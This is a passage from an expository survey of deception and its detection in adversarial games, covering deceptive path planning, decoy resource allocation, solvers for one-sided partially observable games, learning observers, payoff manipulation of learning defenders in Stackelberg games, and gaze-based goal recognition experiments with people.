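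The guarantee covers only attackers who use a walk on the list. The experiments generated the walks with Yen's algorithm, which in its standard form lists routes from shortest to longest. On an open grid, a target ten cells across and ten cells up has 184,756 shortest routes, so a list of 1,000 would contain no detours. An attacker limited to that list could choose an ambiguous route among the shortest ones, but couldn't head for a decoy first.

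A missing route can matter even on the small graph. Suppose that $q(x) = x/4$ and that an unlisted road of length 3 leads from S1 to d2. A defender who waits and sees the attacker at S1 will protect d1. An attacker bound for d2 can therefore go through S1, and the defence will succeed only if the defender committed to d2 at the outset, which happens in a third of cases. The chance of stopping these attackers drops from 42 to 33 percent.

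In the model, all targets also matter equally to the defender, but Bernardini and colleagues expect no difficulty in giving them different weights. They think it would be harder to let the defender protect two targets at once, and they leave for later the case in which the defender sees only part of the attacker's movements.

They also leave an online version, in which the two sides adapt to each other during play, to future research. Computing everything in advance gives the defender an answer for every prefix, so it loses no time thinking while the attacker approaches. But the calculation assumes that the attacker can't react to what the defender does. On the small graph with $q(x) = x/4$, an attacker might be able to see, before it sets out, whether the reserve unit has left its base and for which target. If the unit is heading for the attacker's target, the attacker goes direct to give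 the unit as little time as possible. If the unit hasn't moved, the attacker goes through P. The equilibrium defender then succeeds only a third of the time, whereas committing at once in every case would succeed 37.5 percent of the time.

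## When the defender is the one being read

The attacker is the observer when only the defender knows which of several sites matters, because the defender's allocation of protection gives information about which one it is. For example, an attacker who sees a reserve unit leave for the harbour learns something about what the defender wants to protect. Pan and colleagues model this as the Deceptive Resource Allocation Game, in which the defender can reinforce decoys to draw the attacker away from the real asset.

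The attacker moves on a graph with several candidate assets. One of them is real, drawn at random with probabilities that both sides know, and only the defender learns which. At each step the attacker chooses a road while the defender chooses one asset to reinforce, and both then see each other's choices. The game ends when the attacker reaches any candidate, real or not, or when time runs out. The game is zero-sum. The defender's payoff is the resources it has put into the real asset, minus a penalty if the attacker reaches that asset. As in Aumann and Maschler's game, neither side sees the payoffs during play.

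This reverses the roles in the two-goal path game of Rostobaya and colleagues, where the attacker had the secret and its route didn't depend on the defender's allocations. Here the attacker reroutes in response to the allocations, and the defender can adjust its allocations to the route. The attacker learns nothing about the asset from its own move, but its position affects the defender's next allocation and therefore how much that allocation reveals.

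### A guard and two warehouses

In a small made-up version of this game, one of two warehouses, A or B, holds valuable goods. Both are equally likely to hold them, and only the defender knows which one does. The defender posts its single guard at one warehouse, and the attacker sees where the guard is before choosing one to raid. The defender loses 2 if the attacker raids the goods under guard, 6 if it raids them unguarded, and nothing if it raids the empty warehouse.

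A defender who always guards the goods loses 2, because the attacker raids wherever the guard is. One who always guards A gives nothing away but loses 3 on average, because the attacker raids B. The best plan is to guard the goods three times out of four, which gives these probabilities:

| | Guard at A | Guard at B |
|---|---|---|
| Goods in A | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Goods in B | 1/8 | 3/8 |

An attacker who sees the guard at A believes the goods are there with probability 3/4. The attacker expects $\tfrac34 \times 2 = 1.5$ from raiding A and $\tfrac14 \times 6 = 1.5$ from raiding B, so the defender loses only 1.5.

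Each row of the table, divided by its total, is the defender's strategy for one location of the goods. Each column, divided by its total, is the attacker's belief after seeing where the guard is. Changing the strategy therefore changes the beliefs, and the defender can't judge a strategy without knowing how the attacker will act on them. The defender also has to plan what it would do if the goods were elsewhere, because when they are in A, a guard at A is safer the more often the defender would also have guarded A with the goods in B.

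### Solving for the table directly

Pan and colleagues avoid this entanglement by making the entries of the table the unknowns. Suppose first that only one step is left and the attacker's belief in each asset $\theta$ is a known number $b(\theta)$. Let $\tau_\theta(v)$ be the probability that a defender whose real asset is $\theta$ reinforces $v$, and $r_\theta(u,v)$ its payoff if the attacker moves along $u$. The defender solves

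$$\text{maximize } \ell \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell \le \sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_v \tau_\theta(v)\, r_\theta(u,v) \quad \text{for every } u$$

with each $\tau_\theta$ a proper set of probabilities. The constraints make $\ell$ the payoff against the attacker's best move.

With two steps left, the belief in the last step depends on the defender's strategy in the step before. The constraint for the last step then multiplies one unknown probability by another, and the program is no longer linear. Pan and colleagues replace these products by joint weights. Write $h = (u,v,s)$ for a first step in which the attacker chose $u$, the defender chose $v$ and the attacker ended up at $s$. The weights are

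$$z_\theta(v) = b(\theta)\,\tau_\theta(v), \qquad z_\theta(h,v') = P(s \mid u)\, z_\theta(v)\,\tau_\theta(v' \mid h)$$

where $P(s \mid u)$ allows for moves that sometimes go astray. The program becomes

$$\text{maximize } \ell$$

$$\ell \le \sum_\theta \sum_v r_\theta(u,v)\, z_\theta(v) + \sum_{v,s} \ell(u,v,s) \quad \text{for every } u$$

$$\ell(h) \le \sum_\theta \sum_{v'} r_\theta(u',v')\, z_\theta(h,v') \quad \text{for every } h \text{ and } u'$$

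$$\sum_v z_\theta(v) = b(\theta), \qquad \sum_{v'} z_\theta(h,v') = P(s \mid u)\, z_\theta(v), \qquad z \ge 0$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule cancels because it is the probability of seeing the allocation, and each later payoff is weighted by that same probability. In the warehouse game, the value for a guard at A is the lower of $-2 \times \tfrac38$ and $-6 \times \tfrac18$. Both are −0.75, and the values for the two guard positions add up to −1.5. Longer games add another layer of weights for each step, and dividing the weights by their totals recovers the strategy.

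The weights leave out the attacker's probabilities, so the program computes a response to every route, including those no sensible attacker would take. The defender's guarantee holds against all of them.

The attacker, as the observer, also has a strategy that guarantees its average payoff. The program's dual gives this strategy directly, without requiring any belief about the defender. In the warehouse game, the attacker should raid the guarded warehouse three quarters of the time, which gains it 1.5 on average wherever the goods are and wherever the guard stands.

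Before this game was introduced, Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on the L-P Formulation of Zero-Sum Sequential Games*, wrote such a program for games with the warehouse pattern, where the informed side moves once and the other side sees the move and replies. With ten types, ten moves and ten replies, the program's matrix is 110 by 110, whereas a table of complete strategies would have ten billion rows and as many columns. Ponssard also recovers Aumann and Maschler's concave hull from the program, since each move's column of weights gives one of the posteriors in a split.

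Adding a step to the game of Pan and colleagues increases the computation much more than adding a type does in Ponssard's game. With two assets, four roads out of every place and moves that always succeed, each step multiplies the number of histories by eight, so ten steps give about a billion histories, each with five unknowns. Pan and colleagues note that the program grows only polynomially with the number of assets, but going from two assets to four still multiplies the number of ten-step histories by about a thousand.

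### Decoys only when they pay

Suppose guarding the empty warehouse costs the defender an extra $k$, perhaps in wages for a second shift. If the defender usually guards the goods, the attacker raids the guarded warehouse, so each time the defender guards the empty one instead, it saves 2 but spends an extra $k$. If $k$ is below 2, the defender should guard the empty warehouse a quarter of the time, because doing so more often would make the attacker switch to the unguarded one. If $k$ is above 2, the defender should always guard the goods, even though the attacker would then know exactly where they are.

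Pan and colleagues call this kind of deception purposeful because it appears in the equilibrium only where changing the attacker's beliefs, and so its actions, raises the defender's payoff. They contrast it with methods that maximize a separate deception score, which may keep an attacker confused even when doing so lowers the defender's payoff.

Their numerical example is a 4-by-4 grid with a limit of ten steps. Asset 0 is real with probability 0.2 and lies six steps from the attacker's start, and asset 1 is real with probability 0.8 and lies four steps away. The defender earns 1 for each allocation to the real asset before the attacker reaches either one, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real one. At equilibrium it begins as follows:

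| Real asset | Reinforces asset 0 first | Reinforces asset 1 first |
|---|---|---|
| Asset 0 | 71% | 29% |
| Asset 1 | 16% | 84% |

If the attacker sees asset 0 reinforced, its belief that asset 0 is real rises from 20 to 53 percent. In the history that Pan and colleagues trace, the defender then keeps reinforcing asset 0 whichever asset is real, so the belief stays at 53 percent until the attacker reaches a fork. At that belief, both branches are equally good for the attacker. If the attacker sees asset 1 reinforced first, its belief that asset 1 is real rises to 92 percent. A defender whose real asset is 0 therefore sometimes reinforces the decoy first, which wastes a unit but makes the attacker nearly sure of the wrong asset.

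The defender's expected payoff is −16.68, compared with −20.6 if the attacker knew the real asset, an improvement of 19 percent. Most of that comes from keeping quiet, though. A defender who always reinforced asset 1, whatever the truth, would reveal nothing. The attacker's best reply would be to walk straight to asset 1, and the defender would average

$$0.8 \times (4 - 25) + 0.2 \times 0 = -16.8$$

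The tuned signals add only 0.12 to this. They matter more with the warehouse numbers, because always guarding A was worse than telling the truth.

Pan and colleagues also tested what happens when one side departs from the equilibrium and the other keeps to it. Against the equilibrium attacker, a defender who always reinforces the real asset still gets −16.68, and one who allocates at random gets −16.85. But an attacker who knew that the defender always reinforced the real asset would identify it after one allocation and reduce the defender's payoff to −20.6.

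### Solvers for games in which one side sees everything

The game is a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, in which one player sees the full situation and everything that has happened, while the other gets only partial observations. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020) explain in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* why this is easier than hiding information on both sides. If both players lack information, each has to consider what the other believes, what the other thinks it believes, and so on. In the one-sided case, the informed player can work out the other's belief exactly, and the uninformed player doesn't have to guess what the other believes.

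Their algorithm treats the value of the game as a function of the uninformed player's belief and keeps an upper and a lower bound on it. It simulates play to reach beliefs where the gap is too wide, then tightens the bounds there. It repeats this until the gap at the starting belief is small enough. Horák and colleagues usually make the defender the uninformed player, facing an attacker who may have inside help. The resulting strategy's guarantee still holds if the real attacker knows less. They solved pursuit, patrolling and search games with up to 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions.

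Later hardware and software have raised the limits, but the growth is still exponential. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, adapt the algorithm to an agent whose observations an adversary can falsify. On random game trees with four actions, eight steps took 52 seconds on average. A ten-step tree with 3.1 million states took 2,200 seconds and 8.6 gigabytes of memory. A 12-step problem from the video game Freeway took only two seconds, because Kaplowitz and colleagues could merge states that behaved alike. Merging may also help on the 4-by-4 grid, where the linear program gives each history its own variables even though many histories lead to the same position, time and belief.

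Another way to shrink the problem is to limit the moves that a solver considers. In *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that an informed player with $I$ types needs at most $I$ different actions at any point, however many are available. This again follows from belief splitting, because two posteriors are enough for two types. The result let them solve an American football play with 22 players and ten time steps in under 30 minutes on a laptop. The attacking team hides whether it will run or throw for the first half second. The proof requires that movement involve no chance and that neither side would gain by seeing the other's momentary choice first. The result would not reduce the defender's options in Pan and colleagues' game, where the defender already has exactly one action per type.

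If both sides have hidden information, the solver can't rely on one player knowing the other's belief. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, note that the planning state in such games grows exponentially with the horizon. Their method improves one strategy per player, concentrating on situations where the opponent could exploit that strategy. It often does better than earlier solvers on longer games, though its convergence proof assumes exact updates and enough exploration.

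### Attackers who hide how fast they are

An attacker's secret may also be its ability. In *Deception in Differential Games* (2024), Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues consider two attackers who run at a circular target while a turret at its centre turns to face them one after the other. The attackers share a top speed, either slow or fast, which the turret doesn't know. From some starting positions, the number of attackers who get through depends on whom the turret faces first:

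| Order of capture | Slow attackers | Fast attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, trying for both | 0 | 2 |
| Conservative, securing one | 1 | 1 |

If the turret had to choose an order at the start, the conservative order would guarantee at most one breach. The aggressive order would be better on average only if slow attackers were more likely than fast ones. But the turret can watch before choosing, so fast attackers have a reason to move slowly until it has chosen.

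In *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the turret with a freely moving defender and give each attacker its own top speed. The defender knows only a minimum for each speed. For any set of positions, each attacker has a critical speed above which the defender can't catch it, even by ignoring the other attacker. Hiding their speeds can help the attackers under two conditions. Each known minimum must be below that attacker's critical speed, because otherwise the best order of capture doesn't depend on the hidden speeds. The defender must also be able to catch at least one attacker at its true speed, because two attackers who can both get through anyway gain nothing from deception.

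The attackers then advance at their minimum speeds, whatever their real top speeds are. If no single direction keeps every attacker's critical speed from falling, the defender has to guess. Suppose both minimum speeds are 0.3 times the defender's speed and both critical speeds are 0.6 times it. To stop an attacker's critical speed from falling, the defender must stay within 60 degrees of the best direction for intercepting that attacker, because $\cos 60^\circ = 0.3/0.6$. It can't do this for both attackers if the two best directions are more than 120 degrees apart. If it lets one critical speed drop to 0.55, it is betting that this attacker's top speed isn't between 0.55 and 0.6, because the defender could have caught such an attacker before and now can't.

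The defender gains nothing extra if the bet is right, but if it is wrong, the attackers speed up and the defender catches one fewer than it could have. Moving slowly is also risky for the attackers, because it may let the defender get back into position to catch both. Wu and colleagues therefore have them switch to full speed when the defender is close to regaining that position.

Wu and colleagues map these dilemmas by holding the defender and one attacker fixed and moving the other attacker across the plane. With known minimum speeds of 0.3, the dilemmas cover a substantial part of the map both when the attackers' true speeds are 0.61 and 0.65 and when they are 0.3. In the second case the attackers have no speed in reserve, but the defender can't be sure of that and still has to guess.

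## Repeated encounters with an observer that learns

If a van carries cash across the same city every week, an observer can learn from its past routes and where each one ended, just as people learned from watching Dragan and colleagues' robot for six rounds.

*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human observers with a neural network and runs 400 journeys. The network learns the true goal after every journey, whereas the observer in Aumann and Maschler's game never learns the secret for certain unless the actor reveals it. The network can therefore use each journey to learn the actor's habits for the next one.

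### Retraining after every journey

Each journey has four stages:

1. The actor travels across a grid to its true goal, which is one of five candidates.
2. The observer sees the first 40 to 60 percent of the route and gives each candidate a probability.
3. Once the journey is over, the actor learns those probabilities, while the observer learns the true goal and the whole route.
4. Both sides adjust before the next journey.

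The observer is a recurrent network, which reads the actor's coordinates one after another. Cao and colleagues first train it on shortest paths, so it starts out expecting efficient behaviour, much as the cost-based recognizer does. If $\phi_k$ stands for its internal weights during journey $k$, $\tau_k$ for the route and $G^*$ for the true goal, its update is

$$\phi_{k+1} = \phi_k + \eta\,\nabla_\phi \log P(G^* \mid \tau_k; \phi_k)$$

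This moves the weights a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that would have made the true goal more probable. The observer takes one such step per journey, using only the latest route.

The actor is also a neural network. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching its goal, a penalty for each step, and a bonus that shrinks as the observer's probability for the true goal rises. It is also rewarded for keeping the observer's five probabilities close to equal. If the actor is trained in the obvious way, with a small adjustment after each journey, it is always adapting to the observer it last faced, which has since retrained.

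In Cao and colleagues' method, the actor therefore learns at two speeds. It still adjusts its policy after each journey. After every second journey, it also changes the policy with which it starts the next pair of journeys, in the direction that would have improved its result after those adjustments. The aim is a starting policy that needs only small changes to keep up with the observer.

Their theoretical argument also considers how the actor's route affects the observer's retraining, and therefore how well the next route deceives. A full calculation would include this effect, but it needs derivatives of the observer's network, and the actor sees only the network's predictions. The method's update formula has no term for the effect, and the implementation drops second-order derivatives to save computation. The experiments therefore test learning at two speeds, and give little evidence about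 whether the method works because the actor anticipates the observer's retraining.

### Four hundred journeys

Cao and colleagues ran their main tests on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells with large obstacles, and repeated each series of 400 journeys 100 times. They compared their actor with one that takes the shortest path, one that adjusts only after each journey, and two earlier deceptive planners, AM and DEAM.

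AM tries to keep several goals plausible, and at first it deceived the observer fairly well. But its routes hardly changed, so the observer learned to recognize them. The goals of all four other actors became easier to recognize over successive journeys, and by the last journey the observer identified them early in the route. The two-speed actor kept the probability of its true goal lowest throughout, but its routes were slightly longer than the others'. Cao and colleagues plot these results without giving numbers for the deception rates or path costs, so it is hard to say how much the extra distance added to the deception.

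In another test, pirates chased the actor by heading for whichever goal the observer rated most likely. Cao and colleagues ran 100 trials with each pairing of actor and observer, using pairs that had already met 50, 200 or 400 times. The pirates caught every kind of actor more often when it had met the observer more times. They caught the two-speed actor least often, and its capture rate rose most slowly.

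These results are good evidence against repeating a deceptive *route*, but they don't show that a fixed *strategy* must fail. In the feint game, an actor who feints at random half the time can announce this, and the observer still can't predict the next move. The equilibrium attacker in the game of Rostobaya and colleagues also loses nothing if the defender records its journeys, because its strategy is chosen on the assumption that the defender already knows that strategy. Cao and colleagues didn't test an actor of this kind.

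### Was this observer hard to fool?

An observer that learns only from the latest journey is easy to mislead. In the feint game, an extreme version of this observer expects the actor to repeat its last move, so an actor who alternates between honest moves and feints makes it wrong in every round after the first. An observer who counted past feints would see that half the moves were feints. Cao and colleagues' network changes more gradually than the extreme version, but it never trains on older routes again, which benefits an actor that keeps changing its route.

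The test also depends on how often the goal changes. Cao and colleagues describe the goal both as chosen at random at the start of each journey and as chosen at random, along with the starting point, once for the whole experiment. If the goal stayed the same, an observer who ignored the route and named the previous goal would be right in 399 journeys out of 400, and deceiving the network would show only that it learns slowly. If the goal changes every time, random guessing is right in 20 percent of cases.

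One network with one learning rule can't represent all learning observers. A fairer test would include observers that store all past routes, learn at different speeds, or switch between several recognizers according to how well each has done. It would also withhold the observer's predictions from the actor, since robbers don't normally tell the driver of a cash van which bank they expected. Withholding them would help the observer, while the actor benefits from the pirates always chasing the most likely goal.

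### Learning without a theory of the actor

An observer can switch between recognizers using a no-regret method, whose average regret against the best fixed strategy for the same sequence of moves shrinks to zero. This guarantee holds whatever method the actor uses.

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, give a simple method of this kind. The observer has a list of $n$ rules for interpreting what it sees, each with a weight of 1 at the start. In each round it picks a rule at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Afterwards it works out the loss $\ell_t(i)$ that each rule $i$ would have suffered, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies that rule's weight by $\beta^{\ell_t(i)}$, where $\beta$ is a constant a little below 1. (It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the detour formula.)

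The proof follows the total weight. Let $L_t$ be the observer's expected loss in round $t$. Since $\beta^x \le 1-(1-\beta)x$ for any $x$ between 0 and 1, each round multiplies the total by at most

$$1-(1-\beta)L_t \;\le\; e^{-(1-\beta)L_t}$$

so after $T$ rounds the total is at most $n\,e^{-(1-\beta)\sum L_t}$. But the total can't be less than the weight of the best rule, which is $\beta^{L^*}$ if that rule's losses add up to $L^*$. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

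$$\sum_t L_t \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/\beta)\,L^* + \ln n}{1-\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln n/T})$, this becomes

$$\frac1T\sum_t L_t \;\le\; \frac{L^*}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{T}} + \frac{\ln n}{T}$$

The last two terms shrink as $T$ grows, so the observer's average payoff is at least that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, minus an amount that tends to zero.

If the list contains all the observer's pure strategies, some mixture of them guarantees an expected payoff of at least the value of the game in every round, whatever the actor does. Against any given sequence of moves, a mixture can't do better than the best single rule in it, so the best rule on the list earns at least the value on average. The learning observer therefore earns at least the value minus the same shortfall.

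In the feint game with $c = 0.2$, the two rules are to follow the move or to guess the opposite. Payoffs there run from 0 to 1.2, so the shortfall has to be multiplied by 1.2:

| Rounds | Shortfall | Guarantee against any actor | Against one who feints 80% of the time | Against one who never feints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

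The equilibrium observer earns 0.6 in every case from the first round on. Learning is worse against a perfect opponent and much better against an imperfect one. It also suits an observer who can't solve the game in advance, because the method needs only the losses and not the actor's payoffs or strategy. (Fictitious play also learns from the past, but an actor who can predict its next reply can exploit it.)

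### What the observer has to find out

The shortfall grows slowly as rules are added to the list. After 400 rounds, it is 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale with two rules and 0.20 with a thousand. An observer could therefore include the detour formula with many settings, a neural network, and a rule that guesses at random. With five goals drawn afresh each time, the random rule alone would stop any actor from holding the observer's accuracy below 20 percent in the long run. But the guarantee doesn't cover rules that aren't on the list, and the observer has to update every weight in every round, which is impractical when the list covers all the strategies for a large map.

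The feedback condition is harder to meet because the observer must learn what every rule would have earned, including those it didn't use. This is easy in Cao and colleagues' protocol, where the observer learns the true goal after each journey. In real surveillance, an uncaught smuggler may leave no record of where the goods went.

An observer that learns only its own payoff can still use the methods in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002). These include Exp3.1, which Pechoucek and colleagues used to choose moves in the intrusion-detection game. The average shortfall still falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$, but it grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{n}$, so an observer with a thousand rules needs many more rounds to bring it down. The intrusion detector itself lacks even this feedback, because it doesn't find out during the game which of its readings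 were correct.

The actor may choose its moves in response to everything the observer has done, and may even know the current weights, but it can't know the result of the next random draw. The guarantee still holds, but hindsight becomes a strange standard, because a different strategy might have led the actor to behave differently. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation. Two players who minimize ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 each, but both have high ordinary regret, because defecting would have earned more against the moves the other actually made.

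Policy regret replaces that comparison with one that lets the opponent react, and it is much harder to keep low. An opponent with unlimited memory could punish a player forever for its first move, whatever the player learned afterward. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can succeed without some limits on the opponent's memory. In a zero-sum game this matters less to a cautious defender, who can still guarantee the value of the game however the actor reacts.

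### Teaching the defender the wrong payoffs

Many security models are Stackelberg games in which the defender moves first. The defender commits to a mixed strategy for its guards, and the attacker watches until it knows the probabilities and then picks a target. The two sides' interests need not be exactly opposed, since an attacker may value a target more highly than the defender does. A defender who knew the attacker's payoffs could choose a better strategy, so researchers have designed methods that learn those payoffs from the attacker's responses.

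*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can turn such a method against the defender. In its example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 at either target, while the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B. If it fails, both sides get 0.

| What the defender learns | Guards A | Guards B | Attacker's gain at A | Defender's loss |
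|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: A is worth 3 and B is worth 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| The lie: both are worth 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

In the top row, both targets are equally attractive to the attacker, so the defender can get it to choose A by guarding A very slightly less. In the bottom row, the attacker has responded to every trial strategy as if A were worth only 1. The defender learns to treat the targets alike, and the attacker doubles its gain. The defender can't detect the deception from these responses, because an attacker who really valued both targets at 1 would have responded the same way.

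Splitting the guard equally is also the defender's maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case. The defender would have chosen it with no information, so it gained nothing by trying to learn. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, leading the defender to its maximin strategy is always one of the attacker's best lies.

In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) extend the analysis to all finite Stackelberg games. They prove that, by faking its payoffs, an attacker can induce a given commitment and response if and only if they give the defender at least its maximin payoff. The attacker can threaten to answer every other commitment with the response that hurts the defender most. This threat fails if the attacker's chosen outcome gives the defender less than its maximin payoff, because the defender can guarantee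 that payoff by playing its maximin strategy.

### Why the guarantee still holds

No-regret learning guarantees the defender its maximin payoff, which is the value of the zero-sum game built from the defender's own payoffs. In the example, this is a loss of 1/2. The attacker's lie lowers the defender's payoff to that level but can't lower it further, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee. If the original game is zero-sum, the defender already gets its maximin payoff when the attacker is truthful, so the attacker gains nothing by lying.

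A no-regret method can still leave the defender losing 1/2 per round when it could have lost only 1/4. Suppose the defender in the example keeps learning by Freund and Schapire's method. If every attack fell on A, the defender would soon guard A more. To keep up the lie, the attacker has to switch to B whenever A is better guarded. The attacks then split about equally between the two targets, the defender's probabilities hover around one half, and it loses 1/2 per round. Always guarding A or always guarding B would have lost just as much against those same attacks, so the defender's regret is practically zero. Regret doesn't include the advantage of committing to 3/4 and 1/4 against an attacker who responds honestly.

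The attacker can do even better by steering the defender. If it attacks A in a random 45 percent of rounds and B in the rest, a no-regret defender learns to guard B nearly always. The attacker then gains about $0.45 \times 3 = 1.35$ per round, while the defender loses about 0.45, still within its guarantee. As the share of attacks on A approaches one half, the attacker's gain approaches 1.5. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that the attacker can't exceed that level when the learner has only two actions. When the learner has three or more actions and uses one of several common no-regret methods, an opponent in some games can gain more than it could by committing first. A learner can prevent this by meeting a stricter standard, no swap regret, which requires each action to do well in the rounds when the learner chose it. In zero-sum games, ordinary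 no-regret learning is enough to hold the opponent to the game's value.

### Making the lie unprofitable

A defender who expects lies can change how it uses what it learns. In the two-target example, Gan and colleagues have the defender guard B one percentage point less than the learned strategy recommends. An attacker who claims to value both targets equally must then attack B or reveal the lie. Attacking B gains it about 1/2, less than the 3/4 it would have gained by being honest.

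Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, do something similar for a patrol that covers two conservation areas. Poachers come in two equally likely types, depending on market prices, and one type gains by imitating the other. The patrol can prevent this by steering the imitated type towards the area that the imitator likes less. This lowers the patrol's payoff by 0.005 against poachers who really are of that type, but the others then have no reason to lie, and the patrol's average payoff rises from 0 to almost 0.25. Gan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can even approximate the best set of responses in every game unless P equals NP, although the problem becomes tractable if the defender may randomize over its responses and must make honesty the attacker's best choice.

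These remedies assume that an attacker who imitates another type does so throughout. An attacker could gain more by imitating another type only while the defender is learning and then returning to its true preferences, though the defender would eventually notice the change.

An attacker's patience also affects how much it gains by lying. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) gives a learning defender a method for facing attackers that value a gain now above the same gain later. The defender reacts slowly to each response, so the gain from a lie comes too late to be worth much, and the method tolerates the small lies that remain. But the attacker may be more patient than the defender. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) studies an attacker that doesn't know the defender's payoffs at first. It learns them in the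 early rounds, works out the best lie, and keeps to it from then on.

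## Deceptive people: reading their gaze and provoking them to act

An attacker can lie about its payoffs by attacking a less attractive target for a while. Other behaviour is harder to fake. Most people have to look at a map to plan a route across it, and troops who ignore an attack may suffer losses. An observer can therefore track where people look, or pressure an opponent to respond. It should trust a behaviour more when the actor would lose more by faking it.

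### Hide-and-seek with an eye tracker

*Strategic Gaze* (Hausfeld, Hesler and Goldlücke, 2018) tested whether people can keep their eyes from revealing their plans. A hider chose one of four boxes on a screen while an eye tracker followed their gaze, and a seeker then tried to guess the box. At equilibrium both players choose at random, the hider's gaze reveals nothing, and the seeker is right 25 percent of the time.

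| What the seeker saw | Seeker's success rate |
|---|---|
| No gaze | 29% |
| A recording of a hider whose opponent couldn't see the gaze | 51% |
| Live gaze, with the hider free to choose any box | 29% |
| Live gaze, with the computer picking the hider's box at random | 25% |

When hiders had no reason to control their gaze, a seeker who always picked the box that the hider in the recording looked at last would have been right 72 percent of the time. With live gaze, the same rule would have worked only 30 percent of the time, because most hiders looked at all four boxes and switched quickly between them. Looking at the other boxes didn't hurt their chances, since they chose by pressing a key and didn't need to look at the right box, so $c$ in the feint game was zero.

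Some hiders tried to mislead the seeker instead. When the computer picked the box, hiders who stared at one box and then chose another escaped 90 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent at equilibrium. This happened in only about 20 rounds, but it suggests that seekers tended to trust the gaze even when the hider knew the seeker could see it.

### Combining gaze with movement

Le, Singh and Miller (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, built a recognizer that uses both gaze and movement and tries to correct for deception. For movement it uses a detour formula like the earlier ones. For gaze it gives each goal a probability that depends on how long and how often the person has looked at it. It then multiplies the two and rescales:

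$$P(g \mid \text{moves}, \text{gaze}) \propto e^{-\text{detour}(g)} \times P(g \mid \text{gaze})$$

Without the correction, more looking always makes a goal more likely. The correction assumes that deceivers stare at decoys. People normally keep their eyes on one point for about 300 milliseconds, so Le and colleagues treat much longer looks as suspicious. If $t_g$ is the time in milliseconds that the person has spent looking at goal $g$, the goal's honesty degree is

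$$h(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.05\,(t_g - 350)}}$$

This is 0.92 at 300 milliseconds, 0.5 at 350 and 0.08 at 400.

The recognizer uses the honesty degree twice. First, it reassigns part of the time spent looking at a suspicious goal to the other goals, because a deceiver may be watching the real goal with peripheral vision. Goals farther from the point of gaze receive more of this time, on the assumption that deceivers look away from what they want. Then it multiplies each goal's gaze probability by the goal's honesty degree and rescales the results.

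In this made-up example, a player has looked at a decoy for longer than at the real goal. The credit is 20 percent of the suspicious time, and only looking time counts:

| | Real goal | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking | 300 ms | 450 ms |
| Gaze probability without the correction | 48% | 52% |
| Honesty degree | 0.92 | 0.007 |
| Time after sharing | 389 ms | 455 ms |
| Gaze probability with the correction | 99% | 1% |

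The uncorrected probabilities are close together because they use the logarithm of the looking time. The correction then almost rules out the decoy because of an extra tenth of a second. The formula also doesn't match its justification, since Le and colleagues base the threshold on the length of a single look but define $t_g$ as the total over all looks. An honest player who glances at the goal twice, for 300 milliseconds each time, has a total of 600, which makes the goal's honesty degree practically zero.

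To judge whether a player is being deceptive, Le and colleagues average the honesty degree across the goals. After the first two seconds, they also measure how far the player's gaze is from the piece they are moving, since people normally watch what they are steering. They convert this distance into a similar score, with a threshold of about four centimetres, and use the lower of the two scores. In their first experiment, the average score was below one half when players faked their gaze and significantly higher when they didn't.

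### Thirty people crossing a grid

In that experiment, 30 people steered a vehicle across grids with three to six possible goals. Each person played ten maps in each of three rounds, always in the same order. In the first round, they simply went to the goal. In the second, they chose a route that would deceive an imaginary observer. In the third, they did so again after learning that the researchers would also use their gaze to infer the goal. Before then, they knew about the eye tracker because it had to be calibrated, but they didn't know it would be used this way.

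The recognizers gave the true goal these probabilities, averaged over each journey:

| Evidence used | Honest | Deceptive route, natural gaze | Deceptive route and gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement only | 62% | 35% | 40% |
| Gaze only, uncorrected | 62% | 38% | 24% |
| Gaze only, corrected | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| Both, uncorrected | 64% | 38% | 30% |
| Both, corrected | 64% | 39% | 41% |

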